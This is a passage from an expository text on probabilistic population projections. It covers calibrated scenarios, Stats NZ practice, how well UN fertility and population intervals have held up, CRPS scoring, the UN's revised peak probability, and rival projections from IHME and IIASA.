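Alho's result concerns a date about 30 years ahead and the UN variants of the 1990s, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a fertility difference of half a child per woman in every country is extreme over a century. The result also depends on Alho's own probabilistic forecast. Carter (1998) reviews the approach and describes it as a combination of simple statistical methods and expert judgement. A different judgement about the original variance would change the 42 per cent figure. Anyone who assigns a probability to the range has to make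 an assumption of this kind, and Alho's calculation makes it explicit.

### Making scenarios approximate a distribution

Many statistical offices have software and staff for scenarios but not for simulations. In *Simpler Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, Goldstein (2004) proposed a way for them to get approximate intervals from three runs. An earlier attempt by Lutz and Scherbov had set the high and low fertility scenarios at the limits of the interval for a single year. This made the population ranges too wide, because years of high fertility on a simulated path partly cancel out years of low fertility.

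Goldstein's remedy is to use the interval for the average TFR since the start of the forecast. A simple model shows why this works. Let $X_j$ be the number of daughters per woman in generation $j$. The size of generation $t$ is then

$$G_t = X_t\,X_{t-1}\cdots X_1\,G_0$$

Suppose each $X_j$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the others. After three generations, the standard deviation of $G_3/G_0$ is approximately 0.2 × √3, or 0.35. If a forecaster instead draws one value and uses it for all three generations, as a scenario does, the standard deviation is 0.2 × 3 = 0.60. The average of three independent values has a standard deviation of 0.2/√3, or 0.115. If the forecaster draws the scenario's single value from that narrower distribution, the standard deviation of $G_3/G_0$ is 0.115 × 3 = 0.35, which matches the simulation.

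Goldstein tested this on Lee and Tuljapurkar's model of the United States, using only women and leaving out migration. In that model, the interval for the average TFR has nearly the same width from the 20th to the 80th year, so a constant distance between the scenarios is a reasonable approximation. The "large" scenario combines high fertility with low mortality, and the "small" one does the opposite. The range between them for total population was almost the same as in the full simulation. Combining high fertility with low mortality exaggerates the range, but ignoring short-term swings makes the range for each age group too narrow, and these two errors offset each other.

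Ratios need a further correction, as the results for 2040 show:

| American women in 2040, in millions | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–64 | 64.2 | 78.9 | 94.8 |
| Aged 65 and over | 27.9 | 32.2 | 36.5 |
| Older women per 100 aged 20–64 | 43 | 41 | 39 |

The ratio hardly varies because each scenario makes both age groups large or both small. In the simulation, the sizes of the two groups are almost unrelated at this date. Goldstein therefore calculates the variance of the ratio from the two groups separately:

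$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{O}{W}\right) \approx \left(\frac{\mu_O}{\mu_W}\right)^{2}\left(c_O^2 + c_W^2 - 2\rho\,c_O c_W\right)$$

$O$ and $W$ are the numbers of older and working-age women, $\mu$ is a mean, and $c$ is a standard deviation divided by the mean. The scenarios give $c$ = 0.07 for the older group and 0.10 for the working-age group. If the correlation $\rho$ is zero, the standard deviation of the ratio is 0.41 × √(0.07² + 0.10²), or 0.05. The 95 per cent interval is then 31 to 51 older women per 100 of working age, about five times as wide as the range from the scenarios.

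The method works for about 60 years, for populations with low mortality among the young, and for broad age groups. Goldstein does not recommend it for quantities that accumulate over time, such as a pension fund's balance, without further research. An office that already has a time-series model may as well run the full simulation. An office without one can get the range by asking experts, provided they know that the question is about fertility averaged over several decades, or by measuring how often outcomes fell within its past scenarios. Goldstein cites Michael Stoto's finding that forecasts in industrialised countries had tended to cover about two-thirds of outcomes for population size.

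### When a scenario is the better tool

A scenario can isolate a cause, whereas trajectories selected for high fertility can differ in other ways too. A scenario can also describe a future that appears in no trajectory, such as one where net migration is exactly zero every year or the TFR jumps from 1.0 to 2.1 in a single year. A government might use these scenarios to find out how much of its country's growth depends on migration, or how much the population would shrink even if fertility recovered at once. A probability would add nothing to the answers, because nobody expects either scenario to happen.

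Scenarios are a problem when someone needs to know what to expect. In *On the importance of being uncertain*, Booth (2017) criticises Australian projections as mere what-if scenarios with unrealistic assumptions and no stated probability. Lutz and Goldstein conclude that people interested in uncertainty should use either scenarios without probabilities, to test how much a result depends on an assumption, or fully probabilistic projections. High and low variants that only look like an interval serve neither purpose well. Goldstein's calibrated scenarios are a compromise between scenarios without probabilities and fully probabilistic projections.

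Lutz and Goldstein report the objection that a precise 95 per cent interval suggests more knowledge than anyone has, and they advise forecasters to present such intervals as indicative. They also cite the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe, who considered probabilistic forecasts "too mechanistic" because they disregard most of what researchers know about the causes of demographic change. Lutz and Goldstein think this criticism applies mainly to methods that only extrapolate past rates or past errors. The UN's models largely extrapolate, so it partly applies to them. Their probabilities are useful only if fertility, mortality and migration keep varying much as they have in the past. A scenario doesn't need that assumption, but it doesn't show how likely an outcome is.

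### One trajectory on its own

A single trajectory, such as trajectory 17 followed to 2100, differs from a scenario because it comes from random draws rather than from a premise such as an end to migration or an IPCC storyline in which regions grow apart. In the earlier example of a simulated path, the TFR fell from 1.41 to 1.31 because the computer drew −0.12. The simulation included no recession or housing shortage, so an analyst who attributes the fall to either is inventing a cause for random variation.

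A single trajectory is also a poor forecast. Let $Y$ be the actual future population, $\mu$ the mean of the predictive distribution and $\sigma^2$ its variance. If the model is right, a trajectory value $y^{(i)}$ is an independent draw from the same distribution as $Y$, so

$$E\big[(Y-\mu)^2\big] = \sigma^2, \qquad E\big[(Y-y^{(i)})^2\big] = 2\sigma^2$$

Using a random trajectory as the forecast, instead of the mean of the set, doubles the average squared error, because the trajectory's noise adds to the noise in the real future. With a standard deviation of 2 million people, the typical error is 2.0 million for the mean and 2.8 million for the trajectory. A single trajectory is still a useful example of how irregular a real future may be.

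### How New Zealand publishes both

Dunstan and Ball (2016) report in *Demographic Projections* that Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistical office, is one of the few national offices to use simulations for official projections. They found switching to simulations less difficult than might be expected, partly because an office can introduce the method for one type of projection at a time. Stats NZ uses it for the national population and publishes what-if scenarios alongside the results.

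Stats NZ describes its probabilistic projections and its scenarios differently. It headlined its 2025 release *New Zealand's Population Likely To Reach 6 Million Before 2040*, which is a judgement of likelihood. The median projection assumes an average net gain of 42,000 migrants a year. In a separate scenario with no migration, the population peaks below 5.5 million in the early 2040s (China Daily, 2025). Stats NZ spokesperson Victoria Treliving called that scenario unlikely but said it helped show the impact of migration, according to the Otago Daily Times' *NZ population likely to reach six million by 2040*.

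For regions and districts, Stats NZ still uses deterministic low, medium and high projections. It recommends the medium one for assessing future change, according to its notes reproduced in Figure.NZ's *Components of projected population change and median age by region*. The low projection combines low fertility, high mortality and low net migration, and the high projection reverses all three. Stats NZ describes these as plausible alternatives for each area, independent of the national projections.

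A council planning new housing may need both probabilistic projections and scenarios. The Ministry for the Environment's 2023 *Updated technical advice on using Stats NZ population projections* explains that the actual value has an estimated 25 per cent chance of falling below the national 25th percentile. It allows councils to use the national median with a region's medium projection, but warns that the high and low national figures are not consistent with the high and low regional ones.

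Migration after the COVID-19 pandemic was much higher than assumed in the latest simulations, the 2022 national projections, and there was no comparable earlier period from which to estimate it. In the same guidance, the ministry therefore advised councils to use the 2020 projections for short-term assessments, or to choose a scenario from the 2022 set with higher net migration.

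## How well the intervals have held, and what they leave out

Stats NZ's 2022 projections were wrong about migration almost immediately. One miss shows very little, since 80 per cent intervals are expected to miss one outcome in five. A fair test has to count hits and misses over many forecasts.

Intervals are well calibrated if outcomes fall inside them as often as the stated probability promises. For $n$ forecasts with known outcomes, the share inside, called the coverage, is

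$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{l_k \le y_k \le u_k\}$$

where $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the ends of interval $k$ and $y_k$ is the outcome. For 80 per cent intervals the coverage should be about 80 per cent, with about 10 per cent of outcomes below and 10 per cent above.

Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to do this count, so they test the model on past data. They fit it to data up to some year, project the years that followed, and compare the projections with what happened.

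### Tests on past decades

In 2012 Raftery and his co-workers tested projections of total population by fitting the UN's models to data for 1950–1990 and projecting 159 countries to 2010. Keilman (2020) notes in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* that close to 80 per cent of outcomes fell inside the 80 per cent intervals, and close to 95 per cent inside the 95 per cent intervals. Raftery and colleagues also describe the intervals for the TFR and for women's and men's life expectancy as reasonably well calibrated. But the test excluded 38 countries with generalised HIV epidemics, where mortality followed a very different course. Twenty years is also an easy test for total population, because most of the people alive in 2010 had been born by 1990.

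A longer test exists for fertility alone. Alkema and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Projections of the TFR for All Countries*, fitted the model to data up to 1980 and compared its 80 per cent intervals with six later five-year periods:

| Period | Countries below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1985 | 11% | 78% | 11% |
| 1985–1990 | 10% | 79% | 11% |
| 1990–1995 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
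| 1995–2000 | 21% | 72% | 7% |
| 2000–2005 | 21% | 72% | 7% |
| 2005–2010 | 15% | 78% | 7% |

Average coverage is 76 per cent, near the target, but the misses are lopsided. Between 1995 and 2005, three times as many countries had fertility below their interval as above it, so fertility was falling faster than projected in many countries at once.

### Outcomes that change after the test

For many countries, the outcome used to check an interval is itself an estimate, which the UN later revises. Its estimate of Nigeria's TFR for 2005–2010 rose from 5.32 in the 2008 edition to 5.61 in the next and 5.91 by 2015.

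Liu and Raftery measured how much such revisions matter in the version of their test that they published in 2020. They gave two models only what the UN knew in 2008: the older fertility model, and their own, which allows for uncertainty about past fertility. Then they checked the same 80 per cent intervals for 2005–2010 against successive UN editions:

| Edition supplying the outcomes | Coverage, older model | Coverage, newer model |
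|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 92.9% | 88.0% |
| 2010 | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| 2012 | 62.9% | 79.1% |
| 2015 | 61.3% | 77.7% |
| 2017 | 62.4% | 78.1% |

The older model looks too cautious against the 2008 figures and badly overconfident against those of 2015, although none of its intervals has changed. A test that takes its inputs and its outcomes from the same edition, as the 2011 fertility test did, therefore flatters the model. (With outcomes up to 2015, the published coverage is 64.0 per cent for the older model and 77.8 per cent for the newer one. Both are lower than in Liu and Raftery's 2018 version.)

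The newer model, which the UN now uses, performs much better, but its misses are also lopsided, in the opposite direction. In 2005–2010, 21 per cent of countries were above the 80 per cent interval and only 1 per cent were below it.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can have good coverage without being useful. A forecaster could give four out of every five countries an interval from zero to a trillion people, give the fifth an interval one person wide, and get 80 per cent coverage. Statisticians therefore also use scoring rules, which compare the whole predictive distribution with the outcome and give better scores to distributions that are narrow and close to it.

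Keilman applies several such rules to European forecasts. The one best suited to a trajectory set is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|y^{(i)}-y\right| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|y^{(i)}-y^{(j)}\right|$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, and a lower score is better. The first term is the average distance between the trajectories and the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two trajectories. With the first term alone, forecasters would get the best score on average by putting every trajectory at the median. With both terms, they get the best score on average by giving the distribution they believe in. If all the trajectories are the same, the CRPS is the size of the error.

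Two invented sets of three trajectories, in millions of people, show how the score behaves:

| Trajectories | Score if the outcome is 10 | Score if the outcome is 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11 | 0.22 | 2.56 |
| 6, 10, 14 | 0.89 | 1.89 |

A narrow set of trajectories scores better than a wide one if the outcome is close to the narrow set's centre, and worse if it is not. A score means little by itself, so Keilman uses scores only to compare forecasts.

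Keilman mainly uses forecasts from a European project that simulated 3,000 trajectories per country from 2003 onward. For total population in 2010, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was 0.75 per cent of the mean forecast for the Netherlands and 2.5 per cent for Norway. After the European Union enlarged, far more workers moved to Norway from the Baltic states and eastern Europe than the forecasters expected. In every year from 2004 to 2019, Norway's population was more than one standard deviation from the mean forecast.

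In *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, Alho and Keilman (2026) examine Norway's forecasts again, with data up to 2023. They estimate the forecast numbers of births, deaths and migrants from changes in the size of selected age groups, and find that forecasts of net migration are systematically less accurate than those of births and deaths. This is a reason for caution about the UN's set of trajectories, whose migration model dates only from 2024.

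Simple forecasts are also hard to beat. Liu and Raftery cite a study in which Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä compared 20 methods for forecasting fertility, in 162 variants. Only three probabilistic methods did better than assuming that current birth rates never change. One of the three builds on the UN's model.

### How few independent tests there are

A test on 159 countries seems to give the model 159 chances to be wrong. But countries tend to err together, and Keilman objects for this reason to comparing the observed coverage directly with the stated probability. If $p$ is the true coverage, the standard error of the observed coverage is

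$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)\,r\big)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between one country being inside its interval and another being inside its own. This correlation is weaker than the correlation between the errors themselves, because two countries can miss on opposite sides. For 159 countries, 80 per cent intervals and normally distributed errors, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | $r$ | Equivalent number of independent countries | Standard error, in percentage points |
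|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 159 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 80 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 6 | 16 |

If errors have a correlation of 0.3, an observed coverage of 80 per cent is compatible with a true coverage of about 60 to nearly 100 per cent. Correlated errors also produce more misses on one side of the intervals than the other, even when the model is sound, so the surplus of countries below their intervals in the late 1990s does not prove bias.

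The short record is a tighter limit on testing the intervals. The UN's data begin in 1950 and contain three separate 20-year periods, with 14 years left over for estimating the model, but no period as long as the 77 years of the current projection. Evidence from forecasts made at the time, rather than reconstructed afterwards, covers only about 25 years, according to Alho and Keilman. Experience gives some support to the intervals for 2030, but those for 2100 depend on errors growing over time as the model assumes, which nobody has been able to check.

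### The UN's revision from 30 to 80 per cent

Within about a decade, the UN Population Division raised its estimated probability that world population will peak this century from around 30 to 80 per cent. It attributes the change to fertility falling faster than expected in some of the most populous countries.

Even a good model's probabilities can be revised. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, today's figure is the average of the figures they may give later. Some of those must be much higher than 30 per cent, because the probability will eventually reach 100 per cent if the peak happens. The chance of ever rising from 30 to 80 per cent is at most 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. If it were any higher, the peak would happen more than 30 per cent of the time.

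Getting there within ten years is much less likely, because it requires learning a great deal in that time. Suppose the peak depends on one normally distributed quantity, such as how far fertility falls over the century, and happens if that quantity passes a threshold. Let $R^2$ be the share of its variance that ten years of new data remove. The chance that a forecaster who starts at 30 per cent will be at 80 per cent or more after ten years is then

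$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.52+0.84\sqrt{1-R^2}}{R}\right)$$

where 0.52 and 0.84 are the 70th and 80th percentiles of the standard normal distribution.

| Variance removed in ten years | Narrowing of the interval | Chance of going from 30% to 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 29% | 6% |
| 75% | 50% | 14% |

The first row corresponds to IIASA's 2001 simulations, in which world population after ten years correlated at about 0.41 with world population in 2100. The UN also learned about each country's fertility during its ten years, so a lower row may fit its case better. But even if the new data removed half of the variance, such a large revision would be unusual.

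The population projections suggest the same conclusion. Liu and Raftery give the UN's earlier projection for 2100 as 11.2 billion, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.5 to 13.2 billion. The 2024 projection of 10.2 billion is well inside that interval, but it is a revised forecast, not an outcome, and a forecast should change less in a few years than the eventual outcome may differ from it. Judging by the lower half of the interval, the new figure is about 1.15 standard deviations below the earlier one, whereas a typical ten-year revision, with a correlation of 0.41, would be 0.41 standard deviations.

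Some of the revision came from changes to the model. The average long-run fertility level fell from 1.85 children per woman in the first country-by-country estimates to 1.62 in the 2024 edition, though the two figures do not cover the same countries. The UN also added its migration model. The earlier trajectories varied fertility within one version of the model, so they could not account for changes to the model itself.

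The earlier set was therefore probably too narrow or centred too high, and most likely both. The evidence is limited because it comes from one revision for one world population. The same reasoning applies to the current 80 per cent, which also depends on its model being correct.

### What the 2,000 trajectories do not vary

In its methodology report, the United Nations (2024) encourages users to look at the prediction intervals and not only at the medium scenario. The intervals include only what the simulations vary, however. Several choices are the same on every path, or reflect the judgement of UN staff:

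| Choice in the 2024 set | Effect on the trajectories |
|---|---|
| One starting population for each country | Intervals are too narrow from the first year, especially where censuses are poor |
| Adjusted prior distributions for mortality in 80 countries | Life expectancy paths partly reflect what staff considered plausible |
| Target levels of migration for some countries, with all paths scaled to match | The interval narrows or widens along with the target |
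| No pandemic years in the data for the life expectancy model | Sudden falls in life expectancy are too rare |
| An average long-run TFR of 1.62 | Few paths keep very low fertility until 2100 |

Prior distributions are what the forecaster assumes about the parameters before looking at the data. Changing them can shift the centre of a country's trajectories, change their spread, or both.

Even a small error in the starting population can make a forecast score badly, as happened with France. The European project gave metropolitan France 59.635 million people in 2003, and the French statistical office later put the figure at 60.102 million. The difference of 467,000 is under 1 per cent, but it was large relative to the narrow intervals for the first few years. One of Keilman's scoring rules divides the squared error by the forecast's variance and adds the logarithm of that variance, so lower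 scores are better. France scored 49.6 for 2005 on this rule, and 5.2 after Keilman moved the intervals up by 467,000. Keilman recommends simulating the starting population as well wherever it is uncertain, as Juha Alho and Bruce Spencer have done for Lithuania. The errors can be far larger in countries without reliable registers, and the UN's figure for Togo was wrong by about an eighth.

The missing pandemic years matter less for population than for life expectancy. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would reduce the world's population by only 0.25 per cent, but it could push many countries' life expectancy below its interval for a year or two.

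Adjustments by UN staff may well improve the projections, since the model doesn't account for a recent war or a faulty census. But tests on past data can't show whether they do, because although researchers can refit the model to data up to 1990, they can't reconstruct which countries the staff would have adjusted then, or by how much.

### Whether very low fertility will recover

The long-run level of fertility has the largest effect of these choices on the population of 2100. The UN expects the TFR to average 1.62 in 2100 across 39 countries, including China, but China's TFR is now around one birth per woman, as John Wilmoth told the Los Angeles Times.

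Suppose a country's total fertility rate (TFR) starts at 1.0 and returns towards 1.62 at the speed that Raftery and colleagues estimated, closing 11 per cent of the gap every five years. It covers half the distance in 30 years and reaches about 1.5 after 75, averaging about 1.33 over the period. With a replacement level of 2.1, no migration and 30 years between generations, births after 75 years are about 32 per cent of their initial number. Without the assumed recovery, the TFR would stay at 1.0 and births would fall to 16 per cent, half as many.

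There are reasons to expect some recovery. Alkema and colleagues mention the work of John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney, who showed that the TFR falls temporarily while women are postponing births. If the average age at childbearing rises by $r$ years every year, then

$$\text{TFR} = (1-r)\times\text{TFR without postponement}$$

If the average age at childbearing rises by 0.1 years per year, a TFR that would otherwise be 1.8 falls to 1.62. Once the average age stops rising, the TFR returns to 1.8, even though nobody wants a larger family. By the time of the 2011 paper, the TFR of the United States had recovered from about 1.75 in the mid-1970s to 2.09, and Italy's had partly recovered from a very low level to 1.38.

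The main objection is that the UN estimates the long-run level of fertility only from countries where the TFR has started to rise again. This excludes countries where fertility has only ever fallen, such as South Korea, and so could make the estimate too high. But countries stay in the group if their fertility falls again, which may be one reason the average is now well below 1.85.

In 2011, the earlier model, which assumed that fertility would return to 2.1, gave China's TFR an 80 per cent interval of 1.08 to 2.03 for 2045–2050. The actual rate reached the bottom of that range more than 20 years before that period. Part of the problem was the data, since the UN's estimate for 2005–2010 was 1.77, but Alkema and colleagues noted at the time that several researchers thought the true figure was about 1.5.

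The dispute now extends to the present. Fernández-Villaverde's forecast has world fertility falling below replacement in 2026, some 20 years earlier than the UN's central path implies. That path has population peaking in 2084, which by Cassidy and Goldstein's rule would put the fall to replacement between about 2044 and 2049.

Birth statistics for 2025 and 2026 can provide only limited evidence on this. In the hypothetical country whose TFR starts at 1.3 and tends towards 1.6, the expected TFR after two years is 1.36, and the 80 per cent interval runs from 1.18 to 1.53. The country could have a tenth fewer births than expected and still be inside the interval. Lower births than expected in many countries at once would be stronger evidence against the central path, but because countries' errors are correlated, 50 such countries would provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones. Birth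 figures are also least reliable in countries without full birth registration, many of them in Africa, where much of the world's future population growth will take place.

### Rival projections

In its 2024 report, quoted by endtropy in *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*, the UN names three leading producers of global projections: itself, the Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, in which IIASA is a partner, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, which runs the Global Burden of Disease study. All three use the cohort-component method, so their results differ because they assume different fertility, mortality and migration.

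IHME's 2020 projection has world population peaking at 9.7 billion in 2064 and falling to 8.8 billion by 2100, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.8 to 11.8 billion. The figure of 8.8 billion is below the 95 per cent interval of the UN's earlier projection, which began at 9.5 billion. The UN therefore gave a chance of less than 2.5 per cent to a range of outcomes that IHME considered more likely than not. IHME's wider interval does include the UN's central figure of 11.2 billion.

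Most of the difference comes from fertility, because IHME expects women's education and access to contraception to keep spreading. Leontine Alkema's criticism of IHME's causal assumptions applies here too. If better access lowers fertility less than IHME assumes, its population projection is too low. The UN's model avoids that problem by leaving out causes, but it has to rely on recoveries in other countries to predict what happens after fertility becomes very low.

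IIASA's 2001 projection has a median of 8.4 billion for 2100, also below the UN's earlier interval. Its 80 per cent interval is 6.55 billion wide. The UN's 95 per cent interval was only 3.7 billion wide, although a 95 per cent interval should be wider than an 80 per cent one.

Forecasters disagree about the width of intervals as much as about the centre. Swanson and Tayman estimate uncertainty by fitting an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors, to the history of the world's total population. They then apply the resulting intervals to an existing cohort-component projection. This is much easier than simulating every country, but it gives intervals only for the total, without matching trajectories of births, deaths and migrants.

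The European project that Keilman evaluated based its intervals on the errors of past official forecasts. For countries with fertility below replacement, its 80 per cent intervals for the TFR were about 1.7 children wide on average, compared with 0.6 in the UN's model. Alkema and colleagues defend the narrower intervals by arguing that official forecasters had greatly underestimated how fast fertility would fall, and that their own model would have made much smaller errors. They may be right about fertility, but unexpected migration still took Norway's population far from the European project's mean forecast.

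Keilman gives an even starker comparison for France, between two probabilistic forecasts made for 46 or 47 years ahead. Their 80 per cent intervals for total population are 25.7 million and 6.9 million wide. A pension planner would draw quite different conclusions from the two forecasts, and could not detect this disagreement from either set of trajectories alone.

One remedy is to pool trajectories from several models. By the law of total variance, the variance of the pooled set is the average variance within a model plus the variance between the models' central forecasts. The UN's current forecast for 2100 is 10.2 billion and IHME's is 8.8 billion, so with equal weights the standard deviation between them is 0.7 billion. If each model had a standard deviation of 0.94 billion, which the UN's earlier interval implies, the pooled set's would be 1.17 billion. The pooled interval would be about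 a quarter wider than either model's own.

The weights are a matter of judgement, however, and the result depends on which models are available. Pooling also can't correct an assumption that all the models share. If none of them allows for a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, for example, no trajectory in the pooled set will contain one.
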